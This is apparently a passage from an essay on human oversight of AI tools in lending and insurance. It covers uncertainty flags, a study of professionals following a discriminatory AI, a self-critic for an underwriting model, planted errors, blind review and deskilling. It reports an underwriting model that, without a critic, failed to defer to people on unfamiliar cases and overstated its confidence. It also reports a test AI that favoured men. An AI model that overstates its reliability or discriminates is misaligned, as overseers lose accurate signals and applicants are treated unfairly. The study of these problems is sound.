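*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of unequal treatment under British law. It compares selective abstention, which withholds an uncertain prediction so that the loan officer decides alone, with selective friction, which shows the prediction with a yellow flag warning of the uncertainty.

Lenders often have less data on groups they have historically served badly, so a model may be less certain about them. Under selective abstention, more of these applicants would face a slower decision that depends on which loan officer they get. Under British law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think selective friction is easier to defend, because every applicant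 goes through the same process and the officer keeps the model's information.

They do not claim that the flag leads to better decisions. They worry most about the case where the model leans towards approval, the flag appears, and the loan officer declines. She may have information the model lacks, or the flag may have given her an excuse to act on a prejudice. If that happens more often to some groups than others, the flag harms the people it was supposed to protect.

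As evidence, they say that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. But the study they cite, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, is about bail judges. A few of the judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, but nobody knows how to identify such people in advance. The Chinese lending records are more direct evidence on lenders. They also suggest some favouritism but are less discouraging overall.

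Withholding the AI's estimate instead of flagging it may make little difference to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the estimate on uncertain cases gave almost the same results as showing it, though no participant saw a yellow flag. A flag can also mark the wrong cases. Sargeant and colleagues use a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 and peaks when the model's probability is 50%. A loan with a 50% default risk would score 1 and one with a 9% risk only 0.44, so a bank using this measure could flag the first loan, which is easy to decline, and miss the second, which is a close call.

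### Professionals who knew that the tool discriminated

In an experiment, lending and hiring professionals did not correct a discriminatory tool even though the researchers had told them about the problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

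The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done the tasks that would determine the professionals' pay. For the lending decisions, each had received money, invested it and chosen how much to return. For the hiring decisions, each had added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants.

About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The two groups with an AI were equally likely to follow its advice.

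The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and participants could override the fair AI to act on these preferences. A reviewer can therefore fail to correct a tool's discrimination, or discriminate when the tool does not.

The Commission's accounts give different impressions of how much the advice mattered. EU Policy Lab (2024) said the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Both statements could be true if the professionals followed each AI equally rarely. The paper itself reports that professionals were swayed by the discriminatory AI and overrode the fair one.

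Participants also had little incentive to correct discrimination, because their pay depended only on how much an applicant had repaid or how many sums the applicant had solved. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that expects its loan officers to catch discrimination should tell them what to look for and take account of this work in their appraisals.

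### A critic for the AI and no power to bind

Another approach is to remove errors before the file reaches the underwriter. In Roy and Singh's system for commercial insurance, the model criticises its own draft in response to a second prompt. The output has no field for issuing a policy, so a person has to make every binding decision.

On 500 cases, the critic raised the share of recommendations that matched the experts' decisions from 92% to 96%. It also cut the number of wrong recommendations to bind risky policies from 18 to 5. Agreement rose most on complex files, from 85% to 93%, and only from 98% to 99% on simple ones. In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first draft recommended binding the policy, and the critic flagged the contradiction.

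Without the critic, the system does not always defer to a person when it should. In 20 cases from lines of business it had not been set up for, it expressed uncertainty and deferred only four times without the critic, compared with all 20 times with it. A bank that uses the system's confidence to decide which files to refer to a person could add such a critic to make that confidence more reliable, though 20 cases is a small sample.

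Roy and Singh chose their cases from a curated dataset and say that real submissions are messier, so they regard their results as an upper limit. They list the underwriters' override rate among their measures but give no figure for it. Their experiment therefore shows that the critic improved the recommendations, but it does not show how underwriters used them.

This matters because people may check a better tool less. The critic cut the number of wrong recommendations from about 40 to 20. If underwriters had caught 70% of the original 40, 12 would have got through. With the critic, they would need to catch at least 8 of the remaining 20, or 40%, to let through no more than 12. If the improvement made them stop checking, all 20 would get through, even though a person had approved every policy.

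### Planting known errors

An employer can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human overseers. It reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If experience does not teach reviewers which advice to reject, their employer cannot assume that long-serving staff are good at it.

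Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that the weapon was not really in the bag. This also gives screeners practice at finding weapons, which they might otherwise never see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

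In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions from a supposed AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These were test images, so the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed.

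Suppose an insurer plants 50 wrong recommendations among its underwriters' ordinary files over three months, and the underwriters catch 35, a detection rate of 70%. The 95% interval for that rate is 56% to 81%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage. If the tool makes 200 real errors a year and underwriters catch them at the same rate, they would miss about 60, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 88. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%.

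These intervals assume that catching one error does not change the chance of catching another. If one careless underwriter received 20 of the 50 errors, the uncertainty would be greater. The method is also poor at ranking individuals. An underwriter who catches four of five planted errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the interval runs from 38% to 96%.

The result depends heavily on which errors the insurer plants. Underwriters will catch a bakery classified as a bank, but may miss an outdated inspection report that the summary leaves out. The insurer should reuse mistakes its tool has made, including wrong recommendations to decline and missing facts. It could also plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether underwriters override the tool more often for some groups.

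A planted file must not lead to a real policy or refusal. The insurer could build test files from old applications, or intercept the underwriter's decision before it reaches the broker. The insurer should also record how often the underwriter rejects correct recommendations, because an underwriter who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error.

Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make underwriters more alert. If the tool is wrong on 0.5% of files and the insurer adds one planted error for every 50 files, underwriters will face about five times as many errors as before. The measured detection rate could then be higher than it was before planting began, and it may fall again if the insurer stops.

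### Blind second review

Planted errors can test only for mistakes somebody has thought of. To find others, an insurer can have a second underwriter use the original documents to decide a random sample of files. The review is blind if she sees neither the tool's recommendation nor the first underwriter's decision. Judgement-first screens also hide the recommendation at first, but the same underwriter then sees it and can change her answer.

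When the two underwriters disagree, a senior colleague should settle the disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. Suppose the insurer reviews 300 files on which underwriters accepted the recommendation. The second underwriter disagrees on 40, and the senior colleague finds that the recommendation was wrong on 12 of those. By the senior colleague's standard, at least 4% of the sampled acceptances were therefore mistakes, and the 95% interval for this rate is 2.3% to 6.9%.

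The true rate may be higher, because both underwriters can make the same mistake, such as relying on the restaurant's outdated application form. The second underwriter would catch more of these errors by phoning the broker.

Blind review is expensive. Roy and Singh put the median time for manual underwriting at two hours a file, so reviewing 300 files would take about 600 hours. The insurer could review more large policies and fewer small ones, and weight the results to represent all its files. It could also save money by planting errors to estimate how many mistakes its underwriters catch, and running a smaller blind review to look for kinds of mistakes it had not thought to plant.

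### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording why a reviewer agreed with a prediction as well as why she disagreed. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

An underwriter who is asked "Why do you agree?" can simply copy the tool's reasons. She would find it harder to answer "Which document did you check, and what in it could have changed your decision?" without opening the file. For the restaurant, she might write that she checked the menu for fried food. A manager can compare this answer with the menu and with the system's log of which documents she opened.

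If an answer takes two minutes, requiring one on each of 1,000 files would take 33 hours, while requiring one on a random 10% would take just over three. The underwriter should know about the requirement before she decides, but not which files it will cover, so that she has a reason to read them all. The insurer can test this by introducing the rule for half its teams and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

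### Workload and loss of skill

Referral by confidence saves less time than the number of automated files suggests, because the automated files are the quick ones. Suppose an underwriter spends six hours a day on 30 files, of which 24 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and 6 are hard and take 40 minutes each. If the tool takes over the easy files, it removes 80% of her files but only a third of her work. She can then handle nine hard files in the same six hours. A manager who expects 15 is asking for ten hours' work, and she may respond by reading each file less carefully.

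Her day also becomes more tiring, because she no longer gets a simple renewal between two difficult cases. At the Chinese lender, officers' changes to the AI's terms added almost nothing at the busiest hours. An insurer that introduces referral should therefore set its targets in hours of work or by case difficulty, and check whether reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors late in the day.

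People may also lose the skill they need to review the hard files. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment became "less skilled in their own judgment". But each recruiter reviewed only 44 applications, and lower effort would have produced the same results without any loss of skill.

Better evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

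New underwriters learn from easy files what a normal business looks like. If they see only the files the tool could not handle, they may struggle to recognise an ordinary workshop, let alone notice what is odd about an unusual one.

An insurer could reduce this risk by having people review a small random share of the easy files without seeing the tool's recommendation. In the example above, reviewing 5% of these files would take each underwriter about six minutes a day. Underwriters would still get some practice, and the insurer would learn how often its staff and its tool disagree on files it would otherwise automate. To learn whether declined applicants would have repaid, a lender would also have to approve a few of them at random and accept any losses.
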